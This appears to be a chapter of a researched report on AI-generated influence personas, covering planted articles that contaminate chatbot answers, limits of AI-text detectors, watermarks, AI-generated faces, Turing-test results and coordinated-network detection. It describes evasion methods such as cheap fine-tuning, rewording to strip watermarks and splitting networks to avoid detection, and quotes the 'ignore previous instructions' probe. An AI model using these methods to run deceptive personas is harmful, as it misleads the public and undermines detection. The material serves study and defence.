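Publication in a real newspaper gives an invented author credibility, and other accounts can then cite the article as independent support, as Trolling Stone's fake commenters did in their attacks on *Rolling Stone*. Planted articles can also cast suspicion on others. OpenAI found that one article under Manuel Godsin's name accused Western leaders of targeting South Africa with disinformation. An article can stay online after a company bans the account used to write it. A newspaper that publishes an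 invented expert also gives its readers a reason to doubt real experts.

Planted articles can also reach people through chatbots. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy warn that mass-produced content could contaminate the data that language models learn from. A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false story sooner, so operators have a reason to publish articles that hardly anyone reads. The French advertising agency's sites, for example, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and drew little visible response. Anthropic found that the operators had designed them to rank well in search engines.

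Studies disagree about how often chatbots repeat such material. In June 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, questioned ten chatbots about 19 false stories from John Mark Dougan's network of fake local newspapers. The chatbots repeated the stories as fact in 32 per cent of their answers. Some of the questions were leading and others requested an article based on the false claim, so an ordinary user would probably have seen fewer errors.

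Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), which tested four chatbots on pro-Kremlin claims. Only 5 per cent of 416 answers repeated disinformation. About 8 per cent cited the Pravda network, a group of sites that republish Russian propaganda, and most of these answers concerned subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. If that pattern holds, chatbots are most likely to cite a planted story when its subject is obscure, because they find few other sources.

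### Is the threat overstated?

People who doubt that these personas reach or persuade many people can point to years of weak results. According to Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, Meta concluded after the 2024 elections that the feared effects of AI "did not materialize in a significant way". Anthropic wrote in 2026 that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement. Even the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions, though its audience was much larger than that of most of these operations.

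The usual reply is that these are only the operations that investigators caught. Whether this makes the threat look smaller or larger than it is depends on which operations they tend to catch. Suppose there are 100 operations and ten find a large audience:

| Investigators catch | Failures found | Successes found | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of failures, 20% of successes | 54 | 2 | 4% |
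| 20% of failures, 60% of successes | 18 | 6 | 25% |

The true rate is 10 per cent in both rows. The first row is plausible because skilled operators are harder to catch, and the second because popular content attracts journalists and fact-checkers.

Early detection also lowers the ratings, because Anthropic can see an operation while people are still building it. In several cases it banned the accounts before they could gather an audience, and those cases are weak evidence of how far the operations would have spread without the bans.

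Dark Clark is the best evidence for the reply. The forged recordings in Ecuador and Bolivia had prompted fact-checks or denials months before OpenAI published its report. Their reach had drawn attention to the claims but not to the people behind them. According to NPR, the report gave new information about campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. OpenAI could link the campaigns because the operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. If the operators had written those reports themselves, the highest-rated operation of 2026 might still look like unrelated local rumours.

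Other operators therefore likely remain undiscovered, including some successful ones. It is much less likely that an undiscovered public campaign has changed the views of a whole country, because millions of people would have to see its content, and researchers could study a popular falsehood without knowing who started it. Private conversations are harder to discover, because platforms and researchers may never see them and the people involved may never learn that they were talking to a persona. The published record covers this use of AI personas least, although the experiments found the strongest effects for it.

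## Can a persona be recognised from its text, face or conversation?

A single short post is rarely enough to show that its author is an AI persona. Detection software is more reliable with long articles or many posts from one account, but an operator can make the text much harder to detect for a few dollars. People who look at a good AI portrait or chat with a model for five minutes often do little better than chance at recognising it as AI.

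Text detectors are also limited because they estimate only whether AI wrote a text, while most people want to know whether the author exists. A real Kenyan voter may ask ChatGPT to tidy up a post, and a troll farm may pay someone to write posts by hand for a voter it has invented.

### How text detectors work

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The simplest detectors run a passage through a model and average the log-probabilities of its tokens. AI text tends to use likelier tokens than human writing does, so these detectors flag any passage whose average is above a set threshold. Binoculars, a more refined method, compares the predictions of two related models so that an unusual subject does not by itself make a text look human. Other detectors are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing.

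The best commercial detectors do well on longer texts. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 per cent. All three caught almost everything that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a basic prompt. When the models imitated an author's style from five samples, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent of the passages. For scientific writing they missed about a quarter or more.

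Detectors of AI-written text vary widely in accuracy. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that only Pangram could keep its false positive rate to 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy. Open-source tools misclassified up to 78 per cent of human texts, according to their university's summary (BFI, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025). The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed below 1 per cent even on short texts, but GPTZero and Originality.ai performed poorly on very short ones.

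### Why short posts are harder

A detector that averages over tokens has less to average in a short post, so chance has more influence on the score. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the effect. Suppose a threshold wrongly flags a share α of human texts that are *n₀* tokens long, and the average human score does not depend on length. At *n* tokens the false positive rate becomes

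1 − Φ(*z*√(*n/n₀*)),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and *z* is the value that such a variable exceeds with probability α. A threshold with a 1 per cent false positive rate at 200 tokens would wrongly flag 5 per cent of human texts at 100 tokens and 12 per cent at 50.

Janga and Zhan then tested real detectors on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. For the middle column below, they set Binoculars' threshold to give a nominal 5 per cent false positive rate at 200 tokens and used it for every text length. For the last column, they reset the threshold at each length to keep the rate near 5 per cent.

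| Length in tokens | Human texts wrongly flagged, one threshold | AI texts caught, threshold reset for each length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

Resetting the threshold protects human writers from being wrongly flagged, but the detector then misses most short AI texts. A simple likelihood score wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of ten-token human texts with the 200-token threshold, because short human texts score as less predictable. But even with a threshold set for that length, it caught less than 4 per cent of the AI texts.

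These tests used ordinary AI writing, but an operator can make AI text harder to detect. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) fine-tuned language models, training them further on up to 2,000 real tweets so that they would write in the same style. This cost between 3 cents and $26 per model and took three hours at most. On a test set that was half human and half AI, GPTZero classified 94.5 per cent of tweets correctly when the AI tweets came from the standard GPT-4o, but only 49 per cent when they came from the fine-tuned version, which is no better than chance. A detector trained on the fine-tuned model's own output, which investigators seldom have, reached 72 per cent.

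Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had AI models imitate more than 6,000 real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They measured detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

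Three methods that need no training scored between 0.65 and 0.68 on these messages, and two classifiers trained on other collections scored 0.60 and 0.70. The paper's best classifier, trained on similar imitations, scored 0.97. No detector scored above 0.72 on unseen tweets from real AI-powered bots. Those bots came from a 2023 collection of accounts that had revealed themselves to be bots, so better-run accounts would probably be harder to detect.

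### Non-native writers and edited text

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their text more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-written but made almost no mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged fewer of them.

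*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) reports that Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts of under 300 words. Most social media posts are shorter than that, so the finding is not very reassuring for anyone checking them.

The largest recent test is by Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*. They ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native speakers, each with a version that a professional editor had corrected. For documents from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate depended almost entirely on the detector:

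| Detector | Original wrongly flagged | Edited version wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, a probability method | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RoBERTa, a trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Log-rank, a simple probability score | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same corrections made one detector rate a text as more human and another rate it as more artificial, so at least some of these tools respond to polish as well as authorship. The rates near 100 per cent mostly show that the default thresholds were useless for this material. The study has no comparison group of native writers, so it does not show how much of the error is due to language. Its documents had a median length of 950 words, so Binoculars' excellent result does not apply to tweets.

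Human drafts edited by AI are harder to detect than text that AI wrote from scratch. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports tests of detectors set to a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. EditLens, which is designed for edited text, caught 59 per cent of AI-edited passages in one collection, while Fast-DetectGPT caught 2.5 per cent and Binoculars 0.9 per cent. In another collection, where the AI had made only very small changes, EditLens caught 8 per cent.

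Investigators can catch more edited text by accepting weaker evidence, but they will also accuse more innocent people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. GPTZero's false positive rate was very low when the researchers counted only confident "AI" verdicts, but rose about tenfold when they also counted "mixed" verdicts and required less confidence.

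### Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can exceed the following bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the score Trokhymovych and colleagues used. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much AI and human writing differ. It is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. TV is 0 if AI and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

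The texts a detector flags form a set, so if it flags a share *x* of human texts, it catches at most a share *x* + TV of AI texts, capped at 1. AUROC is the average catch rate as *x* goes from 0 to 1, so averaging this limit over *x* gives the formula.

If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of human and AI text is 0.2, even the best possible detector has an AUROC of no more than 0.68. A detector can catch 90 per cent of AI texts while flagging 1 per cent of human ones only if TV is at least 0.89.

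The theorem does not establish how large TV is in practice. Sadasivan and colleagues assumed that it shrinks as models improve, and supported this with a simplified measurement on four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Epoch AI's results count against a simple version of that assumption, because detectors still caught nearly everything that 2026 models wrote from a basic prompt. The fine-tuned tweets are better support, and they suggest that imitating a particular group of writers reduces TV more than general ability does.

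Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accepted the theorem but replied that it can be applied to many texts together. An investigator can often collect many posts from an account and ask whether AI wrote the whole set. Small differences between human and AI writing add up across the posts, and TV for the set approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows.

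By a standard inequality, TV for *n* independent posts is at least 1 − (1 − TV²)^(*n*/2), where the TV inside the brackets is the value for one post. The detector that Dawkins and colleagues trained on their fine-tuned model was 72 per cent accurate, which implies a TV of at least 0.43 for those tweets. At that value, 22 posts are enough to guarantee a TV of at least 0.89. If TV for one post is only 0.2, the same guarantee takes 109 posts.

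The experiment with real bots supports the reply. One of the classifiers that Trokhymovych and colleagues built scored 0.72 on single messages and about 0.97 when it averaged its results over 20 messages from each account.

An operator can limit this advantage in two ways. The first is to write the posts from one persona file. Such posts are not independent, so 20 of them may contain less evidence than the formula assumes. The second is to spread the work over more accounts. The Philippine campaign for President Marcos used dozens of accounts to post comments, usually of ten words or fewer, and 20 of those contain less text than a single short article. An invented columnist such as Manuel Godsin, with 53 articles, gives a detector far more text to analyse.

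### Watermarks and provenance labels

An AI company can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers do not notice. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the best-known method. Before the model picks each token, software uses the preceding text to put part of the vocabulary on a "green list", in a way that looks random, and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) sets out the test, which in slightly different symbols is

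*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text, *g* is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Unmarked text should contain about γ*T* green tokens, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in such text.

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 70 per cent. The investigator requires a *z* of 4, which unmarked text reaches roughly once in 30,000 cases.

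| | 40-token post | 1,000-token article |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens expected without a watermark | 20 | 500 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 15.8 |
| Green tokens with the watermark | 28 | 700 |
| *z* | 2.5 | 12.6 |
| Green tokens needed to reach *z* = 4 | 33 | 564 |

The article easily passes the threshold, but the post fails. The investigator could lower the threshold to 2.5, but about 8 in every 1,000 unwatermarked posts would then reach it by chance. Pooling posts helps here too, because 25 watermarked posts of 40 tokens contain as much evidence as the article.

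A stronger watermark can be detected in less text. Under favourable settings, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reached an average *z* above 5 with 35 tokens. But the method depends on the model having a choice of words. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, points out that a watermark cannot influence the next token when that token is almost certain, as in a slogan or hashtag that the operator has dictated.

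Watermarks fail with open-weight models because the software that selects the tokens adds the watermark, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can skip that step. The Russian network CopyCop, which runs its own altered versions of Llama 3, could do so easily. Sadasivan and colleagues concluded that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major text generators use them.

An operator could keep using a watermarked model and have another model reword the results. In one study, several rounds of rewording reduced the detection rate for watermarked passages from 99.3 to 9.7 per cent, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. People still rated most of the reworded passages as well written. Someone who works out which words the watermark favours can also plant the pattern in human writing, which would let an operator make a genuine critic look like a bot.

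A provenance label is either a record of origin attached to a file or a visible notice on a post. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, the EU's AI Act requires clear labels on AI-generated content. Labels are useful when the content's creator cooperates, but an operator can remove the record by taking a screenshot of a picture, or use a generator that adds no label, so a missing label is not evidence that a picture is real.

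### Faces

Investigators learned to look for flaws in AI-generated faces because there is no original photograph for an image search to find. The generative adversarial networks (GANs) behind the early portraits were trained on photographs cropped the same way, so they placed the eyes at almost the same point in every picture. A set of profile pictures whose eyes line up this closely is therefore suspicious, even if each face looks real on its own.

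Two studies used the common features of generated faces to estimate how many Twitter accounts had them:

- *Active users.* Yang, Singh and Menczer, in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces* (2024), checked a random sample of 254,275 active users. They estimated that between 0.021 and 0.044 per cent had GAN-generated faces, or at most about 1 in 2,300.
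- *Profile pictures.* Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, examined nearly 15 million pictures and classed 0.052 per cent as AI-generated. That is about 7,800 accounts, some of which showed signs of coordination.

Both figures are old, and neither is a count of state personas. Some people choose an artificial portrait for privacy or fun, and many fake accounts use a stolen photograph or no picture.

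Newer image models have removed some of the old clues and added others. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, inspected 100 faces from each of five generators. Deformed teeth were fairly common in faces from StyleGAN3, released in 2021, but the team found none in those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5. Stable Diffusion usually made skin too smooth. GPT-5's clearest flaw was hair without visible strands, which appeared in 20 to 50 per cent of its pictures.

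In an experiment with 524 people, Guo and colleagues found that AI-generated faces from newer models were not always harder to recognise. Teaching people each model's typical flaws usually improved their accuracy, and those who returned five months later had not become significantly worse. However, such lessons need regular updating, and the study used unretouched pictures, whereas an operator can retouch portraits or generate 50 and keep the best.

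AI-generated images are much harder to recognise when someone has selected the convincing ones. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) chose difficult pictures from the image generator Midjourney and mixed them with real photographs. The 165 participants were right 54 per cent of the time.

Software has improved faster than people at recognising AI-generated faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared young adults with general-purpose AI models that can analyse pictures, using portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. The best models were more accurate than the young adults, but the models' confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. The paper also notes that specialised detectors are less accurate on images from generators that are new to them.

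A persona may be easier to recognise from video than from a portrait. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to detect than text or sound alone. The report cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases.

### Can people tell by talking to it?

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people play a game based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. A questioner exchanged messages with a person and an AI model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Questioners had to choose one, so choosing correctly 50 per cent of the time would mean that they could not tell the difference.

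| AI system | Share of games in which the questioner took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a set of written instructions to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. It doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, and questioners then picked the model as the human more often than they picked the real person. An influence operator who writes a persona file gives a model much the same kind of instructions.

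Questioners made small talk in 61 per cent of games, though questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. They did best when they said something bizarre to see how the other side reacted, or told it to ignore its previous instructions. People who often used chatbots were not consistently better at the game.

The questioners knew that one of their two partners was a machine, whereas a persona's targets usually have no reason to suspect one. But a conversation of about eight messages gives a model few chances to contradict itself, while a persona that talks to someone for months must stay consistent with far more earlier messages.

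A later experiment, *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI can pass for a particular person. The researchers gave a model ten years of one author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues then chatted with both the author and the AI and tried to pick the real author, which they did in 13 of 20 rounds. In another 10 rounds, they chatted with the AI and a friend who was also imitating the author, and they chose the AI seven times.

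Neither result differs significantly from chance, and with only 20 rounds the questioners' true success rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 82 per cent. The rules also helped the impostor, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing a baby elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask about shared memories.

The MEK-aligned operation imitated a real activist from his Telegram posts. In cases like this, a friend who suspects an impostor can ask about something the two of them only ever discussed in person. This is probably the best test available to an ordinary user, but it works only between people who already know each other, so it can't expose an invented persona.

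### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate detector wrongly flags many real users when fakes are rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of fakes but also flags 1 per cent of real users. Among 100,000 accounts, 100 are fake and 99,900 are real. The detector flags 90 of the fakes and 999 of the real users, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags, or about 8 per cent, are right.

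In general, if a share *p* of accounts are fake, the share of correct flags is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *t* is the share of fakes that the detector catches and *f* is its false positive rate. With *t* fixed at 90 per cent, the results vary widely:

| Fakes among the accounts checked | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
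| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47% |
| 1 in 10 | 1% | 91% |

The first row is close to the share of AI-generated profile pictures that Ricker and colleagues found on Twitter. The false positive rates may also be too low. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used detectors set to a 1 per cent false positive rate on standard test collections and found higher rates on ordinary web pages, although its method somewhat overstates them.

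A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on Epoch AI's 495 human-written passages, but a detector with a real false positive rate of 0.6 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of the same result. With that false positive rate, and 1 fake in 1,000 accounts, only 13 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be fake.

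A second check can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two independent tests each had the error rates in the first example, and an investigator acted only on accounts that both flagged, 89 per cent of those accounts would be fake, and the investigator would still catch 81 of the 100 fakes. Two text detectors are unlikely to be that independent, since plain prose by a non-native writer may mislead both.

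The table's last row suggests that it is better to start with a small group of accounts already under suspicion for another reason, such as the timing of their posts or the links between them. Text detectors are much less suitable for scanning a whole platform. Janga and Zhan advise against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone, and Trokhymovych and colleagues say that their models should not ban accounts automatically.

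## Can a network be recognised by how it behaves?

A large, busy network can often be recognised by how it behaves. Accounts run by the same operator tend to share the same links, repost the same messages or act within minutes of each other, and software can find these patterns even when no two posts have the same wording. Small or quiet networks are much harder to find. The software also flags fans, activists and news outlets, who have ordinary reasons to act alike.

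### Scoring one account at a time

Researchers first judged accounts individually. Their most popular tool, Botometer, gave a Twitter account a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for accounts that seemed automated. Users had to choose their own cut-off, and two well-known studies used 0.43 and 0.76.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tracked the scores that Botometer, a bot-detection tool, gave 4,134 accounts over three months. Nearly half the accounts were easy to classify, such as those of members of parliament and self-declared bots. They then adjusted the mix so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots, an estimate for Twitter as a whole. Averaged over the possible cut-offs, only about 50 per cent of the accounts that Botometer flagged were bots. For German politicians and German bots, the figure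 was 27 per cent, compared with the 15 per cent expected from flagging accounts at random.

Bot detectors had looked much better in their developers' tests, and *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) showed why. In one popular test collection, a single yes-or-no question separated humans from bots with 98 per cent accuracy because it picked up quirks in how researchers had gathered the accounts. Models trained on one collection did poorly on others.

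A bot score can also miss a persona with a human operator. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) points out that accounts can coordinate without automation, as troll-farm employees did. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that detectors often fail even on automated accounts as the bots' personas change.

### Comparing accounts in pairs

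Researchers therefore turned to groups of accounts. Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, describe the usual method, which has four steps:

1. *Describe each account.* Count how often it shared each link, reposted each message or used each sequence of hashtags. Give rare items more weight, because many unconnected people share popular ones. To include timing, count only quick actions, such as reposts within ten seconds.
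2. *Compare every pair.* Calculate how similar the two accounts' weighted counts are.
3. *Apply a threshold.* Keep only the pairs whose similarity is above it.
4. *Examine the clusters.* Read the posts and profiles of accounts that remain connected to each other.

The usual measure is cosine similarity. If *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* are two accounts' weighted counts for item *i*, it is

cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²).

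The result is 0 if the accounts have no items in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions.

Suppose an investigator has data on 10,000 accounts and weights each item by log₁₀(10,000/*n*), where *n* is the number of accounts that shared it. A link to an obscure website shared by 10 accounts gets a weight of 3, while a popular news story shared by 1,000 accounts gets a weight of 1.

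| Account | Obscure link 1 | Obscure link 2 | Popular story | Weighted counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | (6, 3, 2) |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 | (3, 6, 2) |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | (0, 0, 3) |

The similarity of A and B is (18 + 18 + 4) / (7 × 7) = 0.82. C's similarity to each is 6 / (7 × 3) = 0.29. With a threshold of 0.5, only A and B stay connected. Without the weights, the similarities would be 0.89 and 0.67, and C would join the cluster only because it shared a popular story.

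A similarity network can find operations that nobody has reported. Before the 2024 US election, *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) used one to pick out X accounts that promoted the Republican candidate and linked to the same outside websites.

### Results on known state operations

Luceri and colleagues tested several versions of the method on 9,663 accounts that Twitter had tied to operations from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They mixed in about 159,000 other accounts that had used the same hashtags.

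Simply flagging pairs of accounts whose similarity passed a threshold worked badly. With the settings from earlier studies, the average AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) was between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the behaviour, and tuning raised it to 0.72 at most. Looking for accounts that resembled many others, even slightly, worked better. Combining five kinds of behaviour also helped, because the operations differed. Shared links connected 94 per cent of the Russian accounts but only 44 per cent of the Cuban ones.

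A classifier trained on the combined network found 70 per cent of the operations' accounts (its recall), and 95 per cent of the accounts it flagged belonged to the operations (its precision).

These figures are probably too favourable, for two reasons:

- *Amount of data.* The researchers had about 5,100 tweets for each operation account but only about 80 for each of the others, so some accounts may have stood out because more was known about them.
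- *Share of fakes.* Almost 6 per cent of the accounts belonged to an operation. Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, found that the share was well under 1 per cent in all four of the Twitter discussions they studied. If it were 1 in 1,000, the same error rates would make only about a quarter of the classifier's flags right.

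*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024) provides a fairer test, with 26 state-backed campaigns and fuller posting histories for the ordinary accounts. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 methods on it. Methods that relied on one behaviour failed when an operation did not use it, so counting shared reposts missed the Iranian campaigns. The paper's own method, which combined timing with four behaviours, ranked first on a measure the paper introduced, narrowly ahead of a method based on synchronised mentions.

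None of the methods was very accurate. Researchers often combine precision and recall in a score called F1, which is 0.4 if both are 40 per cent. The best median F1 among the 20 methods was 0.39. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, reached 0.40 across all behaviours and 0.62 for shared reposts. But they gave their software the number of operation accounts to find, which a real investigator would not know.

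### How much similarity is suspicious?

Recognising a network by its behaviour depends on knowing how much similar behaviour would occur by chance. Two people who post every lunchtime will often post close together, and thousands of strangers may share a breaking story within an hour. The 2026 paper by Iannucci and colleagues compared four definitions of chance. Under the most cautious, which allowed for how quickly everybody else had shared the same item, half of the tests showed no measurable sign of coordination. Under the loosest, every test showed signs of coordination, but genuine users also looked synchronised.

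The paper also works out how strong the signs must be. For each pair of accounts, *p* is the probability that two independent users would act as close together as these two did. The pair's score is −ln *p* − 1, which averages 0 for independent users. If *k* of *n* accounts are coordinating, no test is reliable when their average score is below approximately

min{ √(2 ln(*n/k*)/(*k* − 1)), √2 × *n/k*² }.

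A computer cannot check every possible group, so investigators need faster tests. The two that the paper analyses need an average score above

min{ √*n*/(*k* − 1), √(2*n*(*n* − 1))/(*k*(*k* − 1)) }.

In a population of 10,000 accounts, the limits are:

| Coordinating accounts | No reliable test below | Fast tests work above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.24 | 11.1 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

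In the 26 real operations, the average score was between 0.37 and 3.43, depending on how chance was defined. With scores like those, a group of 1,000 would be easy to detect, but a group of ten would escape both fast tests. An operator could therefore hide a large network by splitting it into small groups that promote different things. The limits are approximate because the model assumes every member of a group behaves alike.

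Finding a tight cluster of accounts proves little, because software finds one almost everywhere. In six cases, the signs of coordination were too weak for any reliable test under the loosest definition of chance. The software still reported a significantly dense cluster in each, but none of them matched the operation better than a random selection of accounts.

### Accounts run by language models

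The labelled operations mostly reused links, hashtags and text, but a language model can reword every post. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested the effect of this rewording by planting invented campaigns among real messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the wars in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, and a language model wrote both its propaganda and the ordinary posts that served as cover.

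| What the detector looks for | AUROC when the campaign is careless | AUROC when it takes precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 if channels copy each other | 0.36–0.53 if each rewords the message |
| Posts at the same time | 0.95–0.97 if all post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if they spread posts over six hours |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four propaganda posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one a day and vaguer claims |

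Comparing meanings worked even when half of a campaign's channels wrote in Russian and half in English. For the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel, even though the method's scores for these campaigns also look high.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulation where a language model wrote the ordinary channels' posts too. Every detector failed there, because the ordinary channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as real ones do. Detectors might have similar problems on a platform where most people wrote with the same model, though real users choose different models and have more varied interests.

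Language-model agents can also coordinate without a script. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, put 50 agents on a simulated social network. Ten had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, and the other 40 played ordinary users. In some runs the ten knew only their goal. In others they also knew who their teammates were, or met regularly to vote on a strategy.

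| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

In the simulation, giving the agents a list of teammates had nearly as much effect as letting them plan together. An operator might therefore need fewer managers, but the agents would still leave a pattern for investigators to find. Even agents that did not know their teammates wrote very similar posts, probably mostly because they shared the same instructions. The simulation makes detection look easier than it would be in practice, because one account in five was part of the operation and the agents' task was to spread a hashtag, not to avoid notice.

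### Fans, activists and newsrooms

Fans who repost a new video as soon as it appears, activists who agree on a hashtag and a time to post it, and newsrooms that publish stories from the same news agencies can all pass the four-step test. In their 2025 paper, Iannucci and colleagues say their software cannot tell malicious coordination from a grassroots campaign, so a person has to look at each cluster.

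The detectors in the Telegram experiment wrongly flagged some groups of genuine channels much more often than others. When set to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the quietest campaign, the detector that compared meanings also flagged 16.6 per cent of the genuine channels. With ten campaign channels among 195 genuine ones, that is about 32 false alarms for every 8 correct flags. It wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27 per cent of those aligned with Iran, but only 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording, however, flagged more than 60 per cent of the Israeli channels during the June 2025 war. These percentages are rough because some of the groups were small, with only eight Israeli channels.

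Researchers can make similar mistakes about governments. Earlier studies reported that different states' operations were coordinating with each other. According to the 2026 paper by Iannucci and colleagues, *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) found no statistical evidence of this once it included ordinary accounts for comparison.

Adding a second kind of clue reduces these errors. Smith and colleagues looked for accounts that promoted the same story and also shared an unrelated trait, such as a recent creation date or the same language errors. Combining the two clues scored 1.3 to 4.8 times as high on their measure of precision and recall as using either alone. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes 68 accounts that posted matching political content, 21 of which also had names consisting of "user" and a long number.

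### Two networks caught by their timing

Anthropic found that the French advertising agency's false news sites had published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other. If websites published at random times of day, two would do so within three minutes about once in 240 attempts, and three about once in 77,000. But genuine newspapers that use the same news agency can also publish a story almost simultaneously. The timing was therefore good evidence of a common source, but the invented reporters were better evidence that the sites were fake.

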